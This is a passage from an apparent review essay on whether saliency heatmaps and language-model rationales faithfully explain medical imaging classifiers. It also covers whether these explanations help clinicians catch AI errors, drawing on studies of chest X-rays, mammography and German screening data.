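A faithful explanation shows what drove the model's output, whereas a plausible one looks right to a clinician. Suppose a classifier labels an X-ray abnormal because of a marker that one hospital puts in the corner of its images. A heatmap highlighting the lung would be plausible but unfaithful, and would falsely reassure the radiologist. A faithful heatmap would highlight the corner, which would look absurd but be far more useful because it would reveal that the classifier relied on the marker.

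One way to test faithfulness is to cover part of the image and see whether the classifier's score drops. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM's maps with the results of covering one patch at a time on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254, which was better than the older methods they tried but still low, since perfect agreement would be 1. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* describes a related test on chest X-rays, which measures how well the classifier maintains its score when it receives only the parts of the image that a heatmap ranks highest. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, while a random selection of image parts scored 0.683, even though Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused to the researchers. They advise caution with the measure. A network trained on whole X-rays may react oddly to fragments, so its response to them may not show what it used in the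 intact image.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the heatmaps at each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a faithful map should change a great deal. Grad-CAM's maps did, but those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. In the Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird was still visible after much of the network had become random, although the plus and minus signs, which separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, no longer matched the original.

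In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so the network could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had never learned to recognise digits. The medical equivalent would be a convincing heatmap from a classifier trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

Later work complicated these verdicts. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. It also passed on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), where a method passed if randomising the model's weights changed its maps more than switching to another patient's image did. Whether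 a method passes therefore depends on the images and the test's design. A pass shows only that the map responds to the model. The map may still be wrong, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* points out that nobody knows what the correct map would be.

### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

Many tests compare heatmaps with radiologists' outlines of the areas where they see disease. Arun and colleagues tested eight heatmap methods this way, scoring each map from 0 to 1 on how well it covered the diseased area and nothing else.

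| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst heatmap method (a smoothed form of Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| One average outline, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average outline does not depend on the patient's image, yet it located pneumonia better than every heatmap method except XRAI. XRAI failed the randomisation test because its maps changed too little when the network's learned weights were randomised. It may have done well on pneumonia by picking out conspicuous areas, where disease often is. A heatmap that highlights the disease is therefore weak evidence that the classifier used the disease.

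Arun and colleagues also trained the same kind of network twice on the same X-rays and compared the two sets of maps. On a scale where identical images score 1, the least consistent method scored 0.176 for pneumothorax, while the networks trained to locate the disease scored 0.976. Hildt describes a similar result for LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour on altered versions of one image. Researchers applied it to three networks that graded dementia from brain scans, each with more than 82% accuracy, and it marked partly different brain regions for each. Either the networks relied on different regions, or the explanations were unreliable. A clinician who saw only one network's map would not know that the maps differed.

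*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heatmap methods with human performance. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, a separate group outlined them again, and the researchers measured how well the second group's outlines and the heatmaps matched the first outlines. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's. It was 76.2% worse for lung lesions, which can be small, but 56.1% better for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The classifier recognised tubes, pacemakers and other devices almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point of the heatmap fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

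The classifier may have recognised devices from something nearby, or Grad-CAM may have put the colour in the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish between these explanations. When a classifier relies on the wrong part of an image, a faithful heatmap will miss the radiologist's outline and score badly, so comparisons with outlines measure plausibility more than faithfulness. *Saliency-Bench*, a benchmark for heatmaps, describes good maps as both highlighting what influences the prediction and aligning the model's rationale with human reasoning, but these aims conflict whenever the model reasons badly. The practical conclusion for clinicians is the same whichever explanation is right. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that Saporta's team concluded heatmaps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

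### Classifiers that use the wrong cues

A classifier learns a shortcut when it relies on a cue that accompanies the diagnosis in its training images but has nothing to do with the disease. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported high accuracy for classifiers trained to detect the infection on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the training data made high accuracy too easy to achieve. If every COVID image comes from one source and every other image from another, a classifier can score perfectly by recognising the source. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that such a system learns to recognise datasets and need not learn anything about the disease.

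Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how a team built a model like those in the published studies, varied it slightly and audited hundreds of versions. The models performed worse on new datasets, and explanation methods then helped the team find the cues responsible, such as arrows on the images.

Explanations worked here because the researchers could look for a pattern across many images. Selvaraju and colleagues had done the same with a network that sorted photographs into doctors and nurses. Grad-CAM's maps repeatedly highlighted faces and hairstyles, and 78% of the doctors in the training photographs were men, while 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced set of photographs rose from 82% to 90%.

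A radiologist with only one X-ray and one heatmap is less able to detect a shortcut. A heatmap centred on an arrow would reveal it, but if the shortcut is a difference in contrast across the whole lung, the heatmap will cover the lung and look reasonable.

### What newer tests have found

Most of the tests of medical heatmaps described so far date from 2020 to 2022, and more recent results for mammography are no more encouraging. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 14 studies that met its criteria in a literature search up to January 2026. In the one study that compared standard heatmap methods directly, the hottest point of Grad-CAM's map fell inside the radiologist's box 41% of the time, compared with 30% and 35% for two newer variants. The results were almost the same for cancers that the classifier had correctly identified,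 so its mistakes do not explain why the hottest point so often fell outside the box.

Methods designed for mammograms seem to do better. One study in the review reported hit rates of 56% and 64%, depending on the kind of map, though on different data. But five of the 14 studies judged their explanations only by whether they looked sensible. Two checked them on images from elsewhere, and none tested them with radiologists.

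The review also questions whether a heatmap should always point at a lesion. Some mammography models predict whether a woman will develop cancer over several years. In one study of such a model, the explanations centred on one area when the cancer was less than about a year away, but covered general features of the breast when it was more than three years away. A diffuse map may well be faithful to the long-range prediction, and a radiologist who expected a single spot would then mistake it for a failure.

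Researchers still use the 2018 randomisation test on new kinds of network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a transformer, a more recent design than the convolutional network. Its developers built this transformer so that people could trace its output to patches of the image. Its maps changed substantially when the researchers randomised the weights, so they met the minimum standard for faithfulness. The test does not measure whether the patches would mean anything to a clinician.

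### Does a clinician need an explanation at all?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explanations of this kind cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. A heatmap shows which part of the image influenced the model but not why, and clinicians assume that the model saw what they would have seen there. The explanation is also an approximation with errors of its own, so a clinician who relies on it has to check both the model's output and the explanation, with no independent way to check the explanation. Ghassemi and her co-authors still see a use for explanations when developers study a model's behaviour over many cases, as the COVID audit did. For individual decisions, they prefer to rely on thorough testing of the model.

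*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper whose many authors include Ghassemi, makes a stronger version of the objection. It argues that if a post hoc explanation matched everything the model computes, people could read the model directly and it would no longer be a black box. Any such explanation must therefore be partly unfaithful, or at least nobody can know that it is faithful. This seems right, but an incomplete explanation can still be useful, just as a street map is useful despite omitting nearly everything about a city. An incomplete explanation is harmful only when what it omits would have changed the clinician's decision. None of the tests above can establish whether that is the case for the particular image the clinician is viewing.

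Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, accepts much of this criticism but argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that developers should build models interpretable by design, so that the explanation is the model's actual computation. Six of the 14 mammography studies that Pesapane and colleagues reviewed took this approach. One model, AsymMirai, predicts cancer risk from local differences between the left and right breast, which radiologists also look for. Others compare parts of the image with learned examples, so that a clinician can see which example led to the result.

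Such designs make the steps visible, but a clinician still has to judge whether the steps are sound. A model may treat two patches as alike for reasons that no radiologist would recognise. One study in the review also found that a model's explanations still highlighted the relevant parts of lesions at outside hospitals, even where its accuracy on some tasks had dropped. A sensible-looking explanation therefore does not guarantee that a model still works, even one that is interpretable by design.

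The philosopher Alex John London doubts that explanation is necessary. In *Artificial intelligence and black-box medical decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Doctors accept treatments because trials have shown they help, and London argues that they should accept classifiers on the same basis.

The COVID classifiers are the best argument against relying on testing alone. DeGrave and colleagues warn that a shortcut may work just as well in a new hospital, so a model can pass an external test without having learned to recognize the disease. They conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their conclusion is compatible with what Ghassemi and her co-authors say if developers and regulators examine explanations across many images before a hospital buys the system. It doesn't imply that a heatmap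 will help a radiologist interpret an individual patient's image.

Testing also does not show which individual flags a radiologist should overrule. In the example of 10,000 women, validation would show that about one flag in ten is a cancer, which may be a good reason to use the classifier but does not help a radiologist separate the 54 true flags from the 497 false ones. If explanations cannot do so either, the radiologist has to decide from the image and the patient's history, using the flag as a prompt to look again. That is a defensible way to work, but it fits poorly with the expectation in US rules that clinicians can review the basis of some software's advice.

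A separate question is whether clinicians will act on advice that comes without reasons. Hildt describes a trial in Copenhagen of a system that monitored emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. The system detected a larger share of arrests than the dispatchers did, and was faster, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who worked without them. Some commentators blame the lack of an explanation, but nobody has studied the dispatchers' reasons. The system's many false alerts, or poor training for the dispatchers who used it, could explain the result just as well.

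## Do explanations help clinicians notice a wrong answer?

To test whether explanations help clinicians overrule a classifier, researchers have to show clinicians advice that is sometimes wrong and vary the explanation that comes with it. It is reasonable to expect explanations to help, because they could give clinicians information with which to question the advice. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) point out that medical professionals are especially likely to follow wrong suggestions when they have little such information. But an explanation could also make wrong advice more convincing.

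### Boxes and comparison images

In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians read chest X-rays with advice from a fictitious AI called ChestAId. Of these, 132 were radiologists, and the others worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters were residents, still in training. For each of eight patients, the physician read a short history, studied the X-ray, and then saw ChestAId's suggested diagnosis with a confidence score and an explanation. The physician could accept the suggestion, edit it or discard it. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong.

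Some physicians saw local explanations, which boxed the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The rest saw global explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's own. The table shows the share of readings that ended in the right diagnosis.

| ChestAId's advice | With local explanations | With global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
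| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians made better use of correct advice with boxes than with the other format. When the advice was wrong, they reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time with either format, and the small difference between formats could be due to chance. Only 429 of the 1,735 readings came with wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. It also had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either format was better than no explanation.

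If the estimates are taken at face value, boxes raise physicians' accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the AI is right and lower it by 2.5 points when it is wrong. They would therefore raise overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time, but only because physicians would follow its correct advice more often.

Physicians' chance of catching an error varied much more with the X-ray than with the explanation. When ChestAId mistook a pneumonia for congested blood vessels in the lung, 24 of 45 physicians still gave the right diagnosis, but only 8 of 58 did when it mistook a rib fracture for a lung nodule. The fracture was hard to see, and barely half of the physicians reported it even when ChestAId had correctly pointed it out. Physicians who can't see the right answer in the image have little basis for rejecting the wrong one, and a box around something else doesn't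 help them see it.

ChestAId's explanations were also better than those of many real products, because three radiologists had made them by hand to imitate a good AI. Even the wrong advice came with carefully made explanations. This resembles the most difficult situation in a clinic, where an error looks as well supported as a correct answer.

Other experiments compare clinicians' performance with and without an explanation, but show little about whether explanations help them notice errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes one by Gaube and colleagues, in which internal and emergency medicine physicians read chest X-rays significantly better with AI annotations on the images, while radiologists improved only slightly. All the advice was correct, so the experiment could not test whether annotations help physicians notice a wrong answer.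 The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second increase was not significant. These averages combine right and wrong predictions, so the heatmaps may have prevented some errors while encouraging others.

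### A heatmap that pointed at the wrong cue

An explanation should be most useful when it reveals that a model has relied on something irrelevant. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians would notice this. Clinicians recruited from hospitals in 13 US states reviewed real cases of patients with respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways.

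University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study of 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Half of them saw a heatmap with each AI prediction. Some predictions came from reasonably accurate models, and others from models the researchers had trained to be biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

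Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The accurate models raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it to 61.7% without heatmaps and 63.9% with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The heatmaps therefore reduced this 11-point drop by about 2 points, and even that difference could be due to chance.

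The heatmaps could have warned clinicians about the model's bias. The University of Michigan article shows an X-ray on which the age-biased model highlighted bones outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. To use the warning, a clinician would have had to know that the colour marked what had influenced the model, realise that bone density is no evidence of pneumonia, and discount the prediction. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, says the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

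Even a clinician who understood the heatmap would have learned only that the model's prediction had a poor basis. The prediction could still be right, since some patients over 80 do have pneumonia. It would be sensible to ignore the prediction and rely on one's own reading, which would have brought accuracy back to about 73%. This kind of explanation can therefore stop an AI from doing harm without supplying the diagnosis.

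### Heatmaps that seemed to halve the errors

The most favourable result comes from an experiment in Milan, which Pesapane and colleagues published in *European Radiology* in 2026. AuntMinnieEurope reports that six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in three rounds at least a month apart. They read alone in the first round, with an AI's recommendation on a scale like BI-RADS in the second, and with both the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap in the third.

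The researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible. In some cases the radiologists saw the recommendation before making a decision. In others they gave a first reading, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. The researchers counted how often the altered recommendation led the radiologists to make an error.

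| Error | AI alone | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong recommendation shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Changed a right first reading to match a wrong recommendation | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

On the mammograms with unaltered recommendations, the radiologists' accuracy was 86.2% when they read alone and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. So they seem to have become better at rejecting wrong advice while still benefiting from the unaltered recommendations, as appropriate reliance requires.

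The heatmaps may not account for all of the improvement, because they always came in the last round, after the radiologists had read each mammogram twice and worked through a full round with the AI. A month's gap makes it harder to remember a particular mammogram, but radiologists may well remember that the AI's grades are often slightly off. As in the Nottingham experiment, the fixed order makes it impossible to separate the effect of the AI display from that of practice.

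The effect also looks larger in the raw counts than in the researchers' statistical model. In the raw counts for recommendations shown first, the odds of an error with heatmaps were about 0.38 times the odds without them, compared with 0.56 times in the adjusted analysis. The adjusted figure is still a substantial fall, but it is based on only six people.

A more serious problem is what the heatmaps showed when the recommendation was wrong. Suppose the AI grades a mammogram as BI-RADS 4, suspicious enough for a biopsy, and the heatmap has a bright spot on a mass. The researchers then change the displayed grade to 3, "probably benign". If they leave the heatmap unchanged, the radiologist sees a low grade next to a bright spot on a mass, and the mismatch suggests that something is wrong. An AI's own errors would seldom give such a clue. If a model misses a mass, it will probably give the mammogram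 a low grade and also leave the mass unmarked on the heatmap, because the grade and the heatmap come from the same computation.

AuntMinnieEurope does not report whether the researchers redrew the heatmaps to fit the altered recommendations. Redrawing them would have removed the most obvious mismatch, but Grad-CAM would then have shown the evidence for a grade to which the model had given a lower probability, and this might have looked weak or scattered. In either case, the model's original output did not contain the error. The experiment therefore supports using heatmaps to catch a wrong label attached to a sound analysis, but gives much weaker support for using them when the model's analysis is wrong. A better test would use the model's own errors with their original heatmaps, and would vary the order of the rounds.

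In a later commentary, Pesapane writes that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He wants radiologists to treat heatmaps as a reason to look again, never as reassurance.

### Reasons in words

Unlike heatmaps, language models can give reasons, which a radiologist can compare with the image and the patient's history. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether such reasons help. They asked each of 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis.

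The researchers kept GPT-4's errors, so the wrong advice came with the model's own reasons for it. They also recorded whether each explanation was correct, since a model can reach the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning. In the lower rows of the table, "followed" means the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's, or the first item on its list.

| | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
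| GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | 15 of 20 cases | 13 of 20 cases | 16 of 20 cases |
| Accuracy compared with radiologists without AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed when diagnosis and explanation were right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed when only the diagnosis was right | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed when only the explanation was right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
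| Followed when both were wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step format produced a significant gain over working without AI. But when the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the AI about as often after a step-by-step argument (30.4%) as after a short answer (30.6%). These figures, from the last row of the table, do not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that an account of the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The step-by-step format seems better at exposing errors only when compared with the list of five, which radiologists followed far more often when it was wrong.

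The radiologists also don't seem to have checked the steps closely. They accepted 94.0% of correct diagnoses with wrong step-by-step explanations, slightly more than when the explanations were also correct. Wrong explanations should have lowered this rate if the radiologists were relying on them to judge the diagnosis. The researchers observe that the correctness of the explanation had little influence on whether radiologists followed the advice.

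Some of the step-by-step format's advantage came from GPT-4 being right more often when it used that format. When the researchers kept only cases on which GPT-4 was equally correct in all formats, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage. Clinicians' accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with short answers, 94.0% with step-by-step arguments and 95.8% with lists. The researchers argue that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice mattered most, and another of their analyses, which adjusts for GPT-4's correctness, still favours the step-by-step format. Under any analysis, however, there is little evidence about catching errors, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the step-by-step cases and the formats were not wrong about the same ones.

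The lists did worst when they were wrong, even though doctors often list alternatives to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. In one case, a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass in that eye and signs of cancer in her liver and bones. She had a melanoma of the eye that had spread, but the list left out melanoma. It began with metastatic carcinoma and also offered lymphoma, sarcoma and two inflammatory conditions. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that physicians stop searching for other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete.

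In the example that Spitzer and colleagues print, the step-by-step answer correctly identified the melanoma, but one step has the heading "Pathological Confirmation". The case description says that surgeons removed the eye to relieve symptoms and obtain tissue, but it gives no test result confirming the diagnosis. A radiologist could notice this by rereading the description, without looking at the images. Most of the other steps also restate the description, so checking them would not show whether GPT-4 had interpreted the images correctly.

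Well-written explanations can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment by Song and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, in which ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from two language models. GPT-5, which received radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o, which received the images themselves, was right in 27%. Better rationales lowered the odds of readers rejecting a right suggestion by about 21%, but raised the odds of their accepting a wrong one by 71%.

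In one of these cases, a model identified a mass in a woman's chest wall as a synovial sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue, but it was a solitary fibrous tumour. The rationale, which scored 4 out of 5 for quality, described a well-defined nodule that took up contrast dye strongly but unevenly. Four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. Checking the scan could have confirmed that the nodule looked as described, but not which tumour it was.

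The association does not prove that well-written rationales caused the errors, because the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad rationales to the same suggestion. A wrong diagnosis may be easier to justify well when it is close to the right one, and readers would then accept it partly because it was a reasonable mistake. Either way, readers most need help catching the errors that come with the best rationales.

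### Trust, speed and confidence

Many studies measure whether clinicians trust or accept an AI rather than whether they catch its errors. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, write that the success of such systems depends on users' trust and reliance, which explanations can influence. Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) conclude from a study in nuclear medicine that explanations make radiologists more willing to accept an AI and give them meaningful information for oversight. Acceptance is worth measuring because clinicians will not use a system they don't accept. But an explanation that makes clinicians accept more of an AI's advice will also make them accept more of its errors, unless it helps them tell correct advice from incorrect.

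ChestAId's boxes increased what the researchers called "simple trust", meaning how quickly physicians brought their diagnosis into line with the advice. This happened with both right and wrong advice. Physicians considered right advice for about 19 seconds when it came with a box and about 23 seconds when it came with a comparison image. They took less than a second longer when the advice was wrong. Saving a few seconds per image matters to a busy department, but it doesn't show that the physicians used the boxes to check the advice.

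Clinicians' own impressions are a poor guide to these effects. The type of explanation changed what the physicians using ChestAId did, but it made no clear difference to how useful they thought its advice was or how confident they felt in their diagnoses. In the experiment with GPT-4, the groups rated the advice as similarly helpful although their accuracy differed. Pesapane also argues that radiologists can't notice automation bias in themselves the way they can notice fatigue.

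Surveys of which explanations clinicians prefer have limited value for oversight, because a high rating does not show that clinicians would notice a wrong answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heatmaps highly for trust and clarity. Another of its studies compared three kinds of explanation with 118 people who were not medical experts. Those who saw counterfactuals, which show how an image would have to change for the AI to change its answer, reported the most understanding, trust and satisfaction. Wagner and Schlippe's clarity ratings for boxes and written reports likewise do not show whether anyone noticed the wrong diagnoses.

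Confidence scores may be more useful if they fall when the AI is likely to be wrong. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, readers were more likely to make the right decision when the model was more confident, according to AuntMinnie. ChestAId's scores could not have helped this way, because the researchers picked them at random between 65% and 94%. Real scores can also mislead. Pesapane warns that an output of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer.

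### Why the results disagree

An explanation helps a clinician catch errors only if it tends to look different when the AI is wrong. In the hypothetical group of 10,000 women at screening, the AI flags 54 women with cancer and 497 without, so just under 10% of its flags are correct. Suppose each flag comes with an explanation, and radiologists find the explanation convincing for 90% of the correct flags and 80% of the incorrect ones. About 49 of the flags with convincing explanations are then correct and 398 incorrect, so the share that is correct rises only to 11%.

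If the explanations were convincing for 90% of the true flags but only 30% of the false ones, about 25% of the convincing flags and fewer than 2% of the unconvincing ones would be right. A radiologist would then have much better reason to reject the unconvincing flags, though rejecting them all would still mean dismissing about five cancers.

Much of the disagreement between the experiments comes from how easily clinicians could tell from an explanation that the answer was wrong. The radiologists who made ChestAId's explanations gave wrong diagnoses the same careful boxes and comparison images as right ones, so the explanations did little to distinguish them. In the Milan experiment, a heatmap left over from the original grade would have clashed with the altered one, and a specialist could have seen this at a glance. The biased models' heatmaps also looked different from sound ones, because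 they highlighted the bones instead of the lungs, but clinicians had to work out what that meant, and most of the harm remained.

An explanation is also more useful if clinicians can check it against the image and it helps them tell one diagnosis from another. A box around a patch of lung shows where to look, and a radiologist may see at once that nothing is there. But if there is a patch, the box can't settle whether it is pneumonia or something else. A written claim that a mass has a spiky edge is more useful because the radiologist can check it and because a spiky edge makes cancer more likely. Readers could check the description in the rationale for the chest-wall tumour, but it did not distinguish between the two diagnoses.

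Explanations are least likely to help when the AI has missed something. When ChestAId wrongly labelled an X-ray with a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest) as normal, 10 of 48 physicians identified the hernia, compared with 149 of 170 when ChestAId identified it. An explanation of a normal result can at best show that the AI detected nothing suspicious. Heatmaps on flagged findings would not have helped the Nottingham readers with the cancers that the AI left unmarked.

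Expertise affects both how much clinicians gain from explanations and how well they resist bad ones. AuntMinnie reports that Song and colleagues found greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. In Milan, the least experienced radiologists gained the most from heatmaps. When a wrong recommendation was shown first, they followed it in 41.7% of cases without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. The most experienced followed it in 30.0% of cases without heatmaps and about one in six with them. Each group had only two radiologists, so these differences are uncertain. Even the least experienced were breast radiologists, who may have known enough to judge a spot once the heatmap had drawn their attention to it.

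Clinicians from other fields may not be able to do this. ChestAId's boxes helped non-radiologist physicians use correct advice only when the AI's stated confidence was high, and helped radiologists only when it was low. The researchers suggest that confident advice with a box was especially persuasive to the non-radiologists. If so, explanations may be most persuasive to the clinicians least able to check them, such as an emergency physician reading an X-ray at night before a radiologist has seen it.

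## Does overruling the AI improve results in practice?

Clinical records usually show how often clinicians disagreed with the AI but not how often they were right to do so. The benefit of overruling the AI depends on both, because overruling removes some errors and adds others.

### The arithmetic of overruling

Suppose an AI sorts 1,000 images into normal and suspicious and gets 50 wrong. A clinician reviews them all and overrules the AI on 60. If 30 of these overrulings are right and 30 are wrong, the clinician has corrected 30 errors and made 30 new ones, so 50 errors remain. If 40 are right and 20 are wrong, 30 errors remain. In general:

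errors remaining = AI's errors − right overrulings + wrong overrulings

On a yes-or-no question, overruling the AI reduces the number of errors if more than half of the overrulings are right. This is difficult when the AI is more accurate than the clinician. Exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the AI must be right in more than half of the disagreements. The radiologist in the earlier example was right in 8 of her 18 disagreements with the AI, so she would have done slightly worse than the AI if she had always insisted on her own answer. To improve on the AI, she has to pick out the disagreements in which she is more likely than usual to be right.

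Counting errors also gives a missed cancer the same weight as a needless recall. If the clinician's 40 correct overrulings spare healthy women a recall and the 20 wrong ones dismiss cancers, errors fall from 50 to 30, but the clinician has probably done harm. If instead 30 correct overrulings find cancers that the AI missed and 30 wrong ones recall healthy women, errors stay at 50, but most people would call the result a success.

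One way to weigh the two errors is to count a missed cancer as equal to k needless recalls. If a flag has a probability p of being a cancer, dismissing it makes sense when p × k is less than 1 − p, that is, when p is below 1/(1 + k). With k = 20, the limit is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule in its model of a radiologist, who acts when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss.

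In the hypothetical group of 10,000 women, rejecting every flag would spare 497 needless recalls, but with k = 20 the 54 dismissed cancers would count as much as 1,080 needless recalls. Rejecting every flag would be worthwhile only if a missed cancer counted for less than about nine needless recalls. Even an overruling that follows the rule can turn out badly. With k = 20, a radiologist is right to dismiss flags with a 2% chance of cancer, but will still dismiss an average of one cancer in every 50 of those flags.

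### Overruling in German screening

The German screening study PRAIM recorded what happened when radiologists disagreed with the AI. It covered 463,094 women, and at least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 of them. The AI tagged 154,891 of these women's examinations as "normal", but about 5% of those still went to a consensus conference because a radiologist had seen something suspicious. An alert appeared when a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts and rejected 1,156. Their median reading time for examinations in the alert category was 99 seconds, far longer than for other examinations, so they don't seem to have dismissed the alerts without considering them.

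| | Sent to consensus despite a "normal" tag | Alert accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 8,032 | 1,077 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 541 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 204 |
| Recalls per cancer | 95 | 2.7 |

Radiologists found ten times as many cancers by accepting the AI's alerts as by overruling its "normal" tags. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers found through alerts would otherwise have been missed. This may be too strong, because a second radiologist also read each examination and might have noticed some of them.

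Letting radiologists overrule the tags mainly added recalls. They found 20 extra cancers but also recalled 1,885 women who did not have cancer. This was worthwhile if finding one cancer justifies more than 94 needless recalls. A recall often means only further imaging, and just 82 of the 1,905 recalled women had a biopsy. When Eisemann and colleagues modelled a programme in which nobody read the tagged examinations, the recall rate was 15% lower than with ordinary double reading. With radiologists reading them, it was 2.5% lower.

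Not all of the 8,032 referrals were overrulings. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI, and the other may have referred the case without seeing the tag. The control group allows a rough comparison, because the software also tagged those examinations but did not show the tags to the radiologists who submitted the readings. Of the 107,164 tagged examinations in the control group, 5.1% went to consensus, almost the same share as in the AI group (5.2%), so there is no sign that the tag made radiologists less willing to refer. Radiologists found fewer cancers among the tagged examinations in the AI group, 1.3 per 10,000 compared with 2.3 in the control group, but with only 45 cancers in the two groups together, chance could explain much of this difference.

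The groups also differed from the start, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. Some read all the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once, and marks made in different viewers did not display properly together at the consensus conference. As a result, the control group had a larger share of difficult examinations, and comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading.

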